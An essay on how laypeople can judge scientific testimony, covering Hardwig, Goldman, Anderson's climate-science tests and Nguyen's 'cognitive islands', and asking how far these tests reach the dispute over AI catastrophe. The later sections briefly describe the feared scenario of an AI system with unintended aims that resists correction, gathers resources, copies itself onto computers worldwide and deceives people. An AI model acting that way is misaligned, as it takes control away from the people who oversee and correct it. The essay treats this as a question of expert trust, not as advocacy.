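# How non-specialists can judge the honesty and epistemic responsibility of scientific testimony, and how far the tests work for AI catastrophe

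## Why do non-specialists have to judge people instead of evidence?

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. Much of it concerns testimony, which here means anything a person accepts on someone else's word, from the time of a train to the age of the universe. A layperson lacks the training or data to assess a scientific question directly, but still has to choose medicines, vote on energy policy and form some view of which dangers are real. Since laypeople cannot weigh the evidence, they have to judge whether the people reporting it deserve trust, which is called second-order assessment.

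In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Being unable to tell does little harm where the doctors agree and have no reason to lie. It is much worse when people with similar training contradict each other about something serious, as they now do over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

### Believing without evidence

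The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by listing things he believes but has no evidence for, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of the carburettor. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not do it for all of them. For some, he might not succeed however long he tried. After struggling unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to follow the case for relativity.

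Scientists also have to rely on other people's word for most of what they use. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, after a similar amount of work on the equipment. One author told Hardwig that many of the others would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. If relying on other people's word were irrational, most of physics would be irrational too.

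In Hardwig's account, a layperson B can have good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe that p. B's belief in p can then be rational even if B is unable to carry out A's inquiry, assess it or even understand it. Many philosophers dislike his conclusion that laypeople who follow Kant's advice to think for themselves will usually end up with worse beliefs on matters where real experts exist. B may raise an objection, but only someone with A's competence can tell whether it is a good one.

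Hardwig thinks B still has no evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B hears about A. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but agrees that experts depend on one another. The two positions are closer than they look, because B's discovery can change how confident B ought to be in p even though it adds nothing that a scientist could put in a paper on p.

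In a later paper (1991), Hardwig called trust in experts "at least partially blind", then dropped the qualifier and called it blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, noticed the change and thought the stronger claim wrong. Suppose a stranger asserts a difficult mathematical proposition. The hearer can find out whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old without doing any mathematics, and the answer matters to whether the claim should be believed. The hearer lacks the expert's reasons for the claim but may have other, simpler reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good.

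Hardwig argues that laypeople can rationally refuse to defer to an expert if they find that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He observes that arguments against the person matter far more to laypeople than to scientists, because a scientist can test a biased colleague's argument, while a layperson can only accept or reject it. This is why the literature pays so much attention to honesty. Hardwig has little to offer laypeople when experts disagree. Unless they can find some way to rank the experts, they must either suspend belief or believe on an admittedly nonrational basis.

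### Two experts who disagree

Goldman starts from that last case, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem, and asks whether a layperson can justifiably trust one putative expert over another when the two contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use. A juror who did not see the crime faces a similar problem when two eyewitnesses disagree, but can make some progress by asking whether each witness was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for equivalent checks on intellectual experts and lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who rate or certify experts, including by awarding degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

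Much of any expert argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which only people inside the field can check, as opposed to exoteric statements, which anyone can check. A novice can therefore seldom follow an argument to its conclusion and accept it on its merits, but can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point the other makes, while her own points go unanswered, that is some sign that she knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and treats it with caution, because a well-coached witness also answers quickly and smoothly.

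Interests are easier to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may fund the more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that their reports were wrong, but it gives readers a reason for caution even if they know no oncology. Bias is harder for a novice to detect when a whole field shares it. Researchers who compete for funds may all overstate their results to outsiders, in which case the colleagues a novice would consult have the same bias.

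Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of the five. Novices can use them even in fields where only experts can work out the answers, because a statement that only experts can check at one time may become one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could know whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, an untrained owner can't say which repair will fix a broken air conditioner, but can feel the cold air once the repairman has fixed it. A repairman who does this repeatedly, when there were countless wrong answers to choose from, is not guessing, so the owner has verified his expertise without acquiring any of it. Novices can then extend their trust to other experts, because people of proven skill train others and can vouch for them.

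Judging experts by their track records works only if the answers to the questions they address eventually become known and someone has recorded how often each expert was right. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up this information about each expert witness. Even perfect knowledge of track records may not be enough. Huang's *Track Records* presents a computer model in which agents can see everyone's record. Under plausible conditions, choosing experts by their records made the whole community less accurate and hid the real experts from it. This result comes from a model, but it is a reason not to treat track records as a gold standard.

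Later philosophers have mostly worked within Goldman's framework. In 2011, for example, Elizabeth Anderson proposed tests for expertise, honesty and responsiveness to criticism. Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that such criteria reliably lead people to better-justified judgments.

### Why a count of heads can mislead

The most common shortcut is to go with the majority. Goldman's objection, the most debated part of his paper, is that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, the agreement of a thousand of them gives an outsider no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone. *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, gives a more everyday example. You are cheating in a logic exam and see that Anna has one answer while Beth and Chad have another. If you saw Chad copy from Beth, his answer gives you no additional reason to side with them.

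The reasoning can be made exact. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. How far X's belief should move a listener depends on the likelihood ratio, that is, how much more probable the belief is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

When a second expert, Y, also believes H, the listener multiplies this by a further ratio:

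P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

For a blind follower both of these probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence about H. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only four times out of five, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Alexandra (2014) explains that counting Y as well as X means counting the same evidence twice.

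Suppose, for illustration, that X would assert H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if H were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. A listener who started at even odds should be 80% confident in H after hearing X assert it. If a second expert who is equally reliable and fully independent also asserts H, the listener's confidence should rise to 94%. The listener's confidence should stay at 80% if the second expert merely repeats X's view, however many other experts repeat it too.

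Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe in detail the main example behind this objection. In it, sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record repeat her forecast of a cold day. They may be good at picking forecasters even if they are poor at forecasting weather. If so, their agreement should make a newcomer more confident in the forecast, even though they all took it from her.

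Coady is right about the forecaster, but the case fits Goldman's formula if the listener is unsure how good X is. Suppose X is either right nine times in ten or no better than a coin toss, and the listener thinks the two equally likely. If the listener also starts at even odds on H, X's word alone should raise confidence in H to 70%. Now suppose Y, who can tell good forecasters from bad and follows only the good ones, agrees with X. Confidence should rise to 90%. Y's agreement is more probable if H is true, because a true forecast more often comes from a good forecaster, so Y is not a non-discriminating reflector. Barnett has some sympathy with the similar idea that a follower who vets the source becomes partly independent of it. The gain runs out quickly, however. In this example, Y's agreement already establishes that X is good, so another follower with the same information adds nothing.

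A novice who wants to rely on the number of experts on each side needs to know how the majority came to agree. Opinions can fail to be independent even when nobody has copied anybody. Barnett imagines millions of people who all sex chickens by one method, which is right 90% of the time, and one person who uses a different but equally reliable method. If they disagree about a chicken, each side is equally likely to be right, because the millions' shared answer is only as reliable as their one method. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from bringing a different perspective, and values both because they give a group more ways to catch its mistakes. Goldman allows that numbers may settle the matter when all or nearly all the other experts take one side and each has thought about it to some degree independently. He adds that such cases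 are rare, and that a more even split gives the novice much less guidance.

### The dispute over AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would be human extinction, or comparably severe and lasting harm, caused by artificial intelligence systems. People who warn of one usually argue that companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work and may succeed, and that nobody has a dependable way to make sure such a system would pursue the aims its makers intended. A system with other aims could have reason to resist correction and gather resources, and if it were capable enough, people might be unable to stop it. Others worry more about people using AI to make weapons. Some doubters think current methods will not produce systems that capable. Others accept that AI could become that capable but deny that it would therefore seek power, or expect engineers to find and fix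 failures as they appear.

Highly credentialed experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable systems, joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A novice therefore cannot dismiss just one side for its commercial interests, because people on both sides have them.

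Climate change is easier for a layperson to judge than AI catastrophe. Instruments already record the warming, and forecasts made decades ago can be compared with what happened, so a good part of the field's record is now exoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that laypeople can check it. The evidence comes from thermometers, ice cores and satellites, so a single shared mistake is unlikely to explain the agreement. In the AI dispute, much of the case on each side is argument about systems that do not exist yet, and agreement among people who have read the same arguments is not independent confirmation. Laypeople can check narrower forecasts, such as what a system will be able to do by a given year, but a good record on capabilities supports a forecaster's view of catastrophe only if the same skill applies to both questions. The main forecast cannot be scored in time to help anyone, because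 nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and the prediction that extinction will not happen would appear correct until it happened.

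## What tests did Elizabeth Anderson propose?

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, also uses climate change as her example in arguing that laypeople can tell which scientists to trust. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson 2011) starts from an old objection to democracy, that ordinary citizens are not competent to do the thinking it requires of them. Anderson doubts this in general but thinks it has more force where a policy depends on technical research. Good policy then has to follow the science, but if voters cannot assess the science, it is hard to see how the policy can be theirs.

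Anderson replies that voters do not need to assess the science. A policy that rests on scientists' word can still be democratic if citizens can judge which scientists are trustworthy and whether those scientists agree. Her defence of democracy therefore depends on how hard these judgments are. She assumes a citizen who has a high-school education and can navigate the web, but has no access to scholarly work that isn't posted there. The information this citizen needs must also appear among the first few results of a simple Google search, or behind a prominent link from one of them, because she thinks it unreasonable to expect the public to search further.

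Goldman called the novice's situation daunting. Jon Kåre Time, a Norwegian journalist who recommends Anderson's criteria to reporters, notes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (2025) that she is much more optimistic.

Anderson's tests apply only to technical questions. Laypeople sometimes have local or practical knowledge that bears on a scientific question, and scientists have no special authority over the value judgments in applied research, so citizens are entitled to object to them. On technical questions, a layperson must judge whether a speaker is in a position to know (expertise), truthfully reports what they believe (honesty), and responds to evidence and arguments against it (epistemic responsibility). Anderson lists markers for each, meaning signs that a layperson can check.

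### Expertise

Anderson ranks speakers on a scale of eight steps, from the least expert to the most:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in an applied science far from the question.
3. Scientists with a doctorate in a different field.
4. Scientists with a doctorate in a different field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician checking the statistics.
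5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field itself.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
7. Scientists whose current findings other experts in the field recognise and build on. Citations, the standing of the journals and major grants all indicate this.
8. Leaders of the field, whose theories won general acceptance or opened up new lines of research, or whose instruments and methods became standard. Major prizes, offices in professional societies and election to bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences are further signs.

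A speaker's word should count for more at each higher step, with especially large increases from the sixth step on. Anderson considers people on the second and third steps to have a low level of expertise in highly technical subjects such as climate science. The scale applies to one field at a time, so a Nobel Prize in chemistry does not by itself place someone above the third step on climate.

Anyone can look up a degree or a list of publications, so this is the easiest of her tests to use. But most of the higher steps on the scale reflect the opinions of other people in the speaker's field, who review papers, cite them and award prizes. A layperson can therefore use the scale to find out which climatologists their peers respect, but not whether climatology itself deserves its reputation.

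### Honesty

Honesty, in Anderson's sense, takes more than saying what one believes. A speaker who reports only some of their beliefs, or leaves out an explanation that the audience needs to avoid misunderstanding, can mislead people without uttering a false sentence. Four things cast doubt on a speaker's honesty:

- a conflict of interest, such as funding from someone who has a stake in people believing the claim
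- past scientific dishonesty, including plagiarism, faked data and repeatedly citing research that does not support the point
- misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data, other misuse of statistics or quotations taken out of context
- persistently misrepresenting what scientific opponents say, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty

Anderson does not regard the list as complete, and she accepts that laypeople will find some cases hard to assess. Some markers are much harder to check than others. A reader can compare a quotation with the original in a few minutes, but to spot cherry-picked data they have to know what the speaker left out, so a layperson will usually depend on a critic to point it out.

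### Epistemic responsibility

An honest expert can still be careless or stubborn. Anderson therefore proposes that laypeople look at how a scientist treats the people who can check the work. A responsible scientist justifies their claims when other inquirers ask them to.

Anderson distinguishes two ways speakers can fail to be epistemically responsible. Dogmatic speakers persist in a claim while ignoring the counterevidence and counterarguments of people with relevant expertise. Arrogant speakers also present the claim as something others should believe on their say-so, while refusing to answer for it. A dogmatist may be right, but by ignoring objections gives outsiders no reason to think the claim rests on the evidence. Arrogance is worse because it gives outsiders a reason to distrust the speaker, who is claiming an authority that scientists earn by answering their critics.

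Anderson's four markers of irresponsibility are:

- evading peer review, by withholding data for no good reason, describing methods too vaguely for others to repeat the work, not submitting it to peer-reviewed journals, or going to the press or politicians before making the case to experts
- dialogic irrationality, which is repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation
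- promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, for example that HIV does not cause AIDS
- choosing to associate with crackpots, by publishing their work or publishing one's own in their outlets

Dialogic irrationality is the most original of Anderson's markers. She illustrates it with an invented exchange about transitional fossils, in which a layperson can see that one side has not replied, however good or bad the other side's evidence is. The marker works only if the layperson can verify that the two sides really engaged with each other. Her crackpot markers cover only theories that the public generally knows to be baseless. This excludes homeopathy, because many laypeople don't know that scientists regard it as baseless. Time calls her objection to going to the press first "perhaps controversial", and there are obvious exceptions, such as a doctor who has found contaminated medicine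 on sale.

### Consensus

Even an expert who passes all of these tests may be wrong, so Anderson wants laypeople to find out what trustworthy experts agree on. She regards disagreement at the edge of research as normal and useful. Scientists with different training, evidence, methods and ways of thinking will together try out more hypotheses and catch more of one another's biases. If the vast majority of such a group reach the same conclusion, it is less likely to result from a shared bias. This partly answers Goldman's worry about the guru whose followers merely repeat him.

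Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment before there is a consensus for the same reason. While experts are still testing rival ideas, a layperson has little basis for taking a side. Once there is a consensus, she thinks laypeople should accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent, or a few of those who agree have made mistakes or behaved dishonestly.

This advice is about what to believe, but people often have to act before they know what to believe. In 1998 the council of the US National Academy of Sciences cited an earlier Academy study that found considerable uncertainty about greenhouse warming but still recommended a prompt response as insurance.

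Anderson names three kinds of evidence for a consensus. Reviews of the peer-reviewed literature show what most work in the field states or assumes. Surveys show what experts think, provided the questions are neutral, the sample is representative and the organisers took care to include only trustworthy experts. The third kind is statements and reports by a field's leaders, for example through a national academy.

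### The climate case

In April 2010, the first lasting result of a Google search for "global warming" was the Wikipedia article. Nearly all the information Anderson uses was in that article or a few links away. The theory she wants a layperson to judge has four parts: the world has warmed in recent decades, greenhouse gases and changes in land use are the principal causes, these come mainly from human activity, and the warming will continue unless people limit greenhouse gases.

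Anderson begins with the scientific literature. Wikipedia described a 2004 review by Naomi Oreskes, who read 928 abstracts of research papers. None rejected human-caused climate change. Three quarters endorsed it or took it for granted, and the rest dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position.

Anderson treats this as evidence of a consensus and also as evidence against the dissenters. If their views are missing from the journals, either they did not submit them, which would be irresponsible, or reviewers found the work too weak, which counts against their expertise. A dissenter could reply that journals reject sound papers because of their conclusions. Anderson answers that the dissenters could then publish a substantial collection of these papers with the referees' comments and their own replies, and that they have not done so. Her answer covers papers that journals rejected,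 but not research that people never started because they expected rejection.

The first survey Anderson cites is by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, who invited 10,257 earth scientists to complete a two-minute questionnaire and received 3,146 responses (30.7%). When asked whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing global temperatures, 82% of respondents said yes. Among those who gave climate science as their area of expertise and had written more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change, 75 out of 77 said yes. This is the 97% that Anderson cites.

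Recognizing the consensus here depends mostly on the scale of expertise. Only 47% of the economic geologists and 64% of the meteorologists said yes, so a layperson who gave every earth scientist equal weight would have seen a large majority but might have hesitated to call it a consensus. The survey included few specialists, but if they were a random sample of such specialists, the true figure would probably lie between 91% and 99%. The wording is a more serious limitation, because a significant factor need not be the principal cause, and Anderson's version of the theory includes the stronger claim. Doran and Zimmerman (2009) responded to published comments on the survey in *Reply to Comments on “Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change”*, which appeared in the same journal later that year. Responding to critics in this way counts in their favor under Anderson's responsibility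 test.

William Anderegg and colleagues (2010) built a database of researchers from public records instead of using questionnaires. Anderson reports that 97–98% of those with at least 20 published climate papers supported the theory. The unconvinced had published about half as many papers, and other scientists cited them far less.

Anderegg's team classed people as unconvinced if they had signed public statements sceptical of human-caused climate change. They defended this on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2010), noting that only three of their 1,372 researchers fell into both the convinced and unconvinced groups, two of them because they had unwittingly added their names to a statement they did not support. An earlier RealClimate post (2010) was more guarded, warning that classifying scientists by anything beyond a policy position they have declared themselves risks guilt by association.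 It suggested that people lose credibility through what they say, rather than through whom they sign letters with. The same objection applies to Anderson's marker about associating with crackpots, which is easy to check but is weak evidence of the quality of a person's own work.

Anderson cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, for statements by leaders of the field. In 2007 the panel judged it at least 90% likely that human activity had caused most of the warming. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory of human-caused warming, and Wikipedia reported that no scientific body of national or international standing rejected it.

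The papers, surveys and reports all showed a consensus, but they were not independent in Goldman's sense, because many of the scientists who write the papers also answer the surveys and draft the reports. A layperson should therefore treat the three kinds of evidence as checks on what climate scientists believe, not as three separate confirmations that they are right.

### The Oregon Petition

The dissenters could also cite large numbers of scientists. Arthur Robinson, who ran a small research institute in Oregon, organised a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement to limit greenhouse gases, and circulated it in 1998 and 2007. According to Skeptic magazine, he sent it to people on the mailing list of a directory of American scientists, with a 12-page review of the science and a cover letter from Frederick Seitz, a past president of the National Academy of Sciences. Science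 News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* describes the sparsely attended press briefing at which Robinson announced that more than 30,000 scientists had signed.

Anderson writes that 31,072 people had signed by 2008. Only 3,697, or 12%, claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science, and only 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate. Most of the others therefore belonged on the second or third step of her scale. Seitz's former office did not put him on the eighth step, because he was a physicist and the office did not make him a leader in climate science.

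In 2001 *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed a climate-related doctorate. Anderson reports that it found one active climate researcher, six people who would no longer sign, and eight who had signed after an informal evaluation. The magazine's full results are slightly more favorable to the petition. It identified 26 of the 30, and 11 of them still agreed with the petition: the active researcher, two others with relevant expertise, and the eight who had evaluated it informally. Three did not remember the petition, five never answered, and one had died. Roughly extrapolating from the sample, the magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition, which it considered a respectable number but a small fraction of the field.

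The petition showed that some qualified people dissented, but not what share they were, because it didn't count the people who received the card and didn't sign it. Signers agreed that there was no convincing evidence of "catastrophic heating". A scientist could believe that and still think human activity is a significant cause of warming, so some signers could have answered yes to Doran and Zimmerman's question without contradicting themselves.

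The petition also fails the honesty test. Robinson's review was laid out like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Anderson notes that it carried a fake volume number, page numbers and publication date. The Academy announced in 1998 that it had nothing to do with the petition and that no peer-reviewed journal had published the article. Robinson said he had copied the format because scientists like to read it, and did not mean to fool anyone. Laypeople unable to judge the review's claims about the climate could easily have read the Academy's announcement.

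A search described in Grist's *Of phony petitions and attacks on science* required only the skills that Anderson assumes. Of 100 petition signers looked up on Google, about 2% were scientists with training relevant to climatology, about 15% were other scientists or physicians, and 40% had no scientific credentials. The rest did not turn up. Grist treats the missing names as suspicious, but the search would also have missed a retired engineer with no web page.

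Anderson then considers a report by the Republican staff of a US Senate committee, which listed more than 700 scientists who supposedly rejected the theory. A critical website showed that many were not scientists and that others accepted the theory and had protested in vain against their inclusion. Some of those listed received money from the oil industry, and some believed in creationism. The list fails Anderson's tests on expertise, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and crackpot theories. A layperson has to get these facts from the report's opponents but can check them name by name.

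### The hockey stick

Anderson's main example for responsiveness to criticism is a dispute over past temperatures. Reliable instrumental records cover only about the last 150 years, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from "proxy" evidence such as tree rings, corals and ice cores (National Research Council, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years*, 2006). In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used proxies to reconstruct Northern Hemisphere temperatures, eventually going back 1,000 years. Their graph is nearly level for centuries and then climbs steeply, so it became known as the "hockey stick".

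Stephen McIntyre, a mining consultant, and Ross McKitrick, an economist, published a critique of the reconstruction in 2003. Congress later asked for a review, and the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, appointed a committee. Anderson says that in 2006 the committee found errors in the reconstruction but confirmed the substance of its results.

Her summary is fair but leaves out how the committee's confidence varied. The committee had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years and less confidence about the period from 900 to 1600. It called the claim about the full thousand years "plausible". It advised against the statistical method that McIntyre and McKitrick had attacked but found that the method had little effect on the result. The National Academies' *High Confidence That Planet Is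 Warmest in 400 Years* (2006) adds that such reconstructions are not the primary evidence that humans are warming the planet, so the theory would have survived even if the critics had discredited the graph.

On Anderson's scale of expertise, McIntyre and McKitrick rank no higher than the fourth step, but a layperson who relied on that ranking alone would have ignored a criticism that was partly right. Anderson judges the two sides by how they behaved afterwards. She says that climate scientists who face an accusation investigate it, drop what turns out to be wrong and carry on from the corrected findings. As evidence she cites new work that Mann published in 2004, but that was two years before the committee reported. *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), by Mann, Bradley, Hughes and others, is a better example. It followed the committee's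 suggestions, used far more proxy data and again found the recent warming unusual.

Others continued to allege fraud. Members of the committee had said publicly that they found no sign of data manipulation, but Anderson observes that the Senate report kept adding accusations and never removed any that scientists had refuted. In December 2009 a congressman told the House of Representatives that the committee had discredited Mann. The committee's chairman, Gerald North, replied that its conclusions essentially matched the hockey stick. The markers of dialogic irrationality and false accusations of dishonesty both apply to such speakers, and a reader can recognize them without knowing anything about tree rings.

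The dispute is less one-sided than Anderson suggests. In *Hockey Stick Affirmed*, a blog post about the committee's press conference, Appell (2006) noted that its members also thought Mann should have made his data more widely available. Limited sharing of data is a mild version of Anderson's first marker of irresponsibility. She also writes that "climate change denialists" do not publish their criticisms in peer-reviewed journals. That is truer of the politicians than of McIntyre and McKitrick, who published in a journal, tried to get a longer analysis into *Nature* and raised points that the committee took up. Laypeople need to apply the responsibility test to each speaker separately, because people who share a conclusion can behave very differently.

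### Why climate was a favourable case

Anderson concludes that a layperson can easily make these judgments about climate change, but she does not claim that most people do. Gallup found that the share of Americans who believed most scientists think global warming is occurring fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She blames misleading media reports, the separation of people with different politics, and "cultural cognition", the tendency to trust experts whose claims suit one's values.

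Several features of the case made the judgments easier. Climatology was a mature field with a large literature, so publication counts and citations helped identify the experts. Experts agreed so overwhelmingly that a layperson could misjudge a few individuals, or rely on a flawed survey, and still reach the right answer. The dispute had also left a public record. Critics and defenders linked to each other's arguments, an official committee had examined the main accusation, and volunteers had summarised much of this on Wikipedia in terms a high-school graduate could follow.

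The philosopher Michael Fuerstein pointed out to Anderson that other questions are less clear-cut. A web search on his example, supply-side economics, turned up a mass of confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson says there is a consensus that tax cuts do not pay for themselves through growth within the current range of US tax rates. She considers the lack of readable sources a "democratic deficit" that knowledgeable citizens should correct. Until they do, a layperson who follows her advice will suspend judgment on a question she says experts have settled.

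## Who is an expert on a catastrophe that has never happened?

Anderson's scale of expertise ranks people within a field but doesn't show whether the field itself is reliable. No field has a record of predicting catastrophes caused by AI, because no such catastrophe has happened. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks when outsiders can check a field, and what happens to them when they can't.

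### How outsiders check a field

Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it produces results that an average adult can recognise as successes. Axe-throwing is obvious because anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious too. Few passengers could follow the calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash. That record gives them a reason to trust the profession's standards, and so to take an individual engineer's licence or publications seriously. Obviousness is a matter of degree. Accounting is less obvious, for example, because checking an accountant's work may take some algebra.

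A domain is subtle if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen admits that he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. An outsider to a subtle domain may be listening to a fraud or to a sincere expert in a worthless discipline, and even genuine experts may disagree.

Outsiders can sometimes judge experts in one field through a neighbouring field whose results are easier to check. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, who calls it indirect calibration. Particle physics is hard for an outsider to judge, but nuclear engineers rely on its results, and anyone can tell whether a reactor runs or a bomb explodes. An outsider can therefore trust the engineers because their reactors run, and the physicists because the engineers trust them. Nguyen calls a domain isolated if it has no such connection.

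A cognitive island is a domain that is both subtle and isolated, so that only experts can tell who the experts are. Nguyen thinks the most likely candidates are morality and aesthetics. An immoral person would not recognise good moral advice, and no other field depends on the judgments of jazz critics. He calls near-islands cognitive swamps. In these, tests of expertise exist but for a time are too difficult or obscure to help outsiders much. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

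### Choosing an adviser on an island

Nguyen considers three problems that people face on an island and thinks only one is insoluble. The credentials problem comes from Michael Cholbi, who argues that moral experts are useless because people who can recognise them do not need their advice, and people who need it cannot recognise them. Nguyen replies that most people fall between these two groups. He imagines a friend, Samantha, who takes moments to reach moral conclusions that take him a month. If he has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism, he can sensibly rely on her judgment. Cholbi's argument still applies to complete novices, and Nguyen thinks macroeconomics would have many of them if it turned out to be an island.

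The agreement problem arises when people rate advisers by how often the advisers agree with them. They could identify advisers as good as themselves but none better, because they would see every disagreement as the adviser's mistake. Nguyen proposes looking at how the agreement came about. Suppose an adviser keeps giving a student arguments that the student had not thought of but accepts on reflection. The student then has good reason to think the adviser's judgment is better than his own, even though he has relied on his own judgment throughout.

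A public licence, in Nguyen's sense, is a way of rating experts that all sides accept, so that experts can settle disputes. He sees no way to get one on an island, where people use their own views on the question to rate the experts. Those who disagree about the question will therefore disagree about the experts too. Sarah McGrath observes that there is no test of moral judgment equivalent to an eye exam. Libertarians and progressives may accept the same list of economists and still trust different names on it.

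This can produce what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People rely on experts to correct them, choose those experts by their own judgment, and have no independent check on either. Those who start with fairly sound judgment pick good advisers and improve, while those who start with flawed judgment pick flawed advisers, whose agreement makes them more confident. Nguyen finds this more frightening than the echo chambers that partisan broadcasters build on purpose, because it can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. One proposed escape is to listen to everybody without filtering, but in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models this worked only if the most confident people were also the most accurate.

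### Is AI catastrophe an island?

Building AI systems is largely an obvious domain. Anyone can see whether a program translates a letter or solves a puzzle with a known answer, so outsiders have good reason to trust machine-learning researchers about how to build such programs.

Indirect calibration does not extend this trust to claims about catastrophe. Reactors are evidence for particle physics because engineers use particle physics to build them. Arguments about AI catastrophe draw on machine learning, but engineers can build a chatbot without knowing whether a far more capable system would seize power, so a working chatbot is not evidence for any answer to that question.

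Claims about AI catastrophe could become better linked to results that outsiders can check. Suppose safety researchers had a theory of why systems develop aims their makers did not intend, and engineers used it to prevent misbehaviour that outsiders could see. That success would support the theory much as working reactors support nuclear physics. Incidents provide a weaker link. A theory that predicts deception under certain conditions gains support if investigators find deception under those conditions, and loses support if they look properly and find none. But even a confirmed case is much better evidence that systems can deceive people than that people would lose control of them.

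A novice can also understand the claim that AI will cause human extinction, unlike a theorem in number theory. Nguyen notes that everyone can understand a forecast of rain when it is made, even though no one can verify it yet. For these reasons AI catastrophe looks more like a swamp than an island, but it may remain a swamp for as long as the decision matters.

The licensing problem already applies when people choose which experts to consult. People who think the question is mainly about neural networks will consult the inventors of neural networks, while people who regard it as one more prediction of doom will prefer forecasters or historians, who know how such predictions usually turn out. Each choice favours a particular answer. Someone who finds the warnings silly will tend to think the doubters sensible and feel reassured by their dismissals, and someone who finds the warnings compelling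 will do the same with safety researchers. Either could be in a runaway echo chamber while believing they were simply consulting the experts.

### What kind of experience counts?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all on the top step of Anderson's scale in machine learning, so the scale cannot help a layperson choose between them. A person's step also depends on which field is considered relevant. A famous machine-learning researcher who has never worked on AI safety, the study of how to make systems do what their makers intend, is only on about the fourth step in that field. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, may be only on the first or second step in either field, because the scale doesn't take correct predictions into account.

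The usual warning has four steps: an AI system becomes highly capable, it has aims that nobody controls, it resists correction, and people fail to stop it. Different kinds of experience are relevant to different steps. People who build AI systems know what current methods can do and how training goes wrong, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments could shut down a system that had copied itself onto computers around the world.

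Safety research bears most directly on whether makers can control a system's aims. But many people enter the field because they are already worried, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to join. Researchers who think the subject is silly mostly don't publish on it, so the literature contains few of their objections.

Historians and economists of technology know how slowly many inventions spread and how often societies adapted to them. That knowledge helps in judging how quickly AI could take over important work and how institutions might respond. It helps less in judging whether AI would pursue aims of its own, since steam engines and power stations had none. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI resembles past technologies in the ways that matter.

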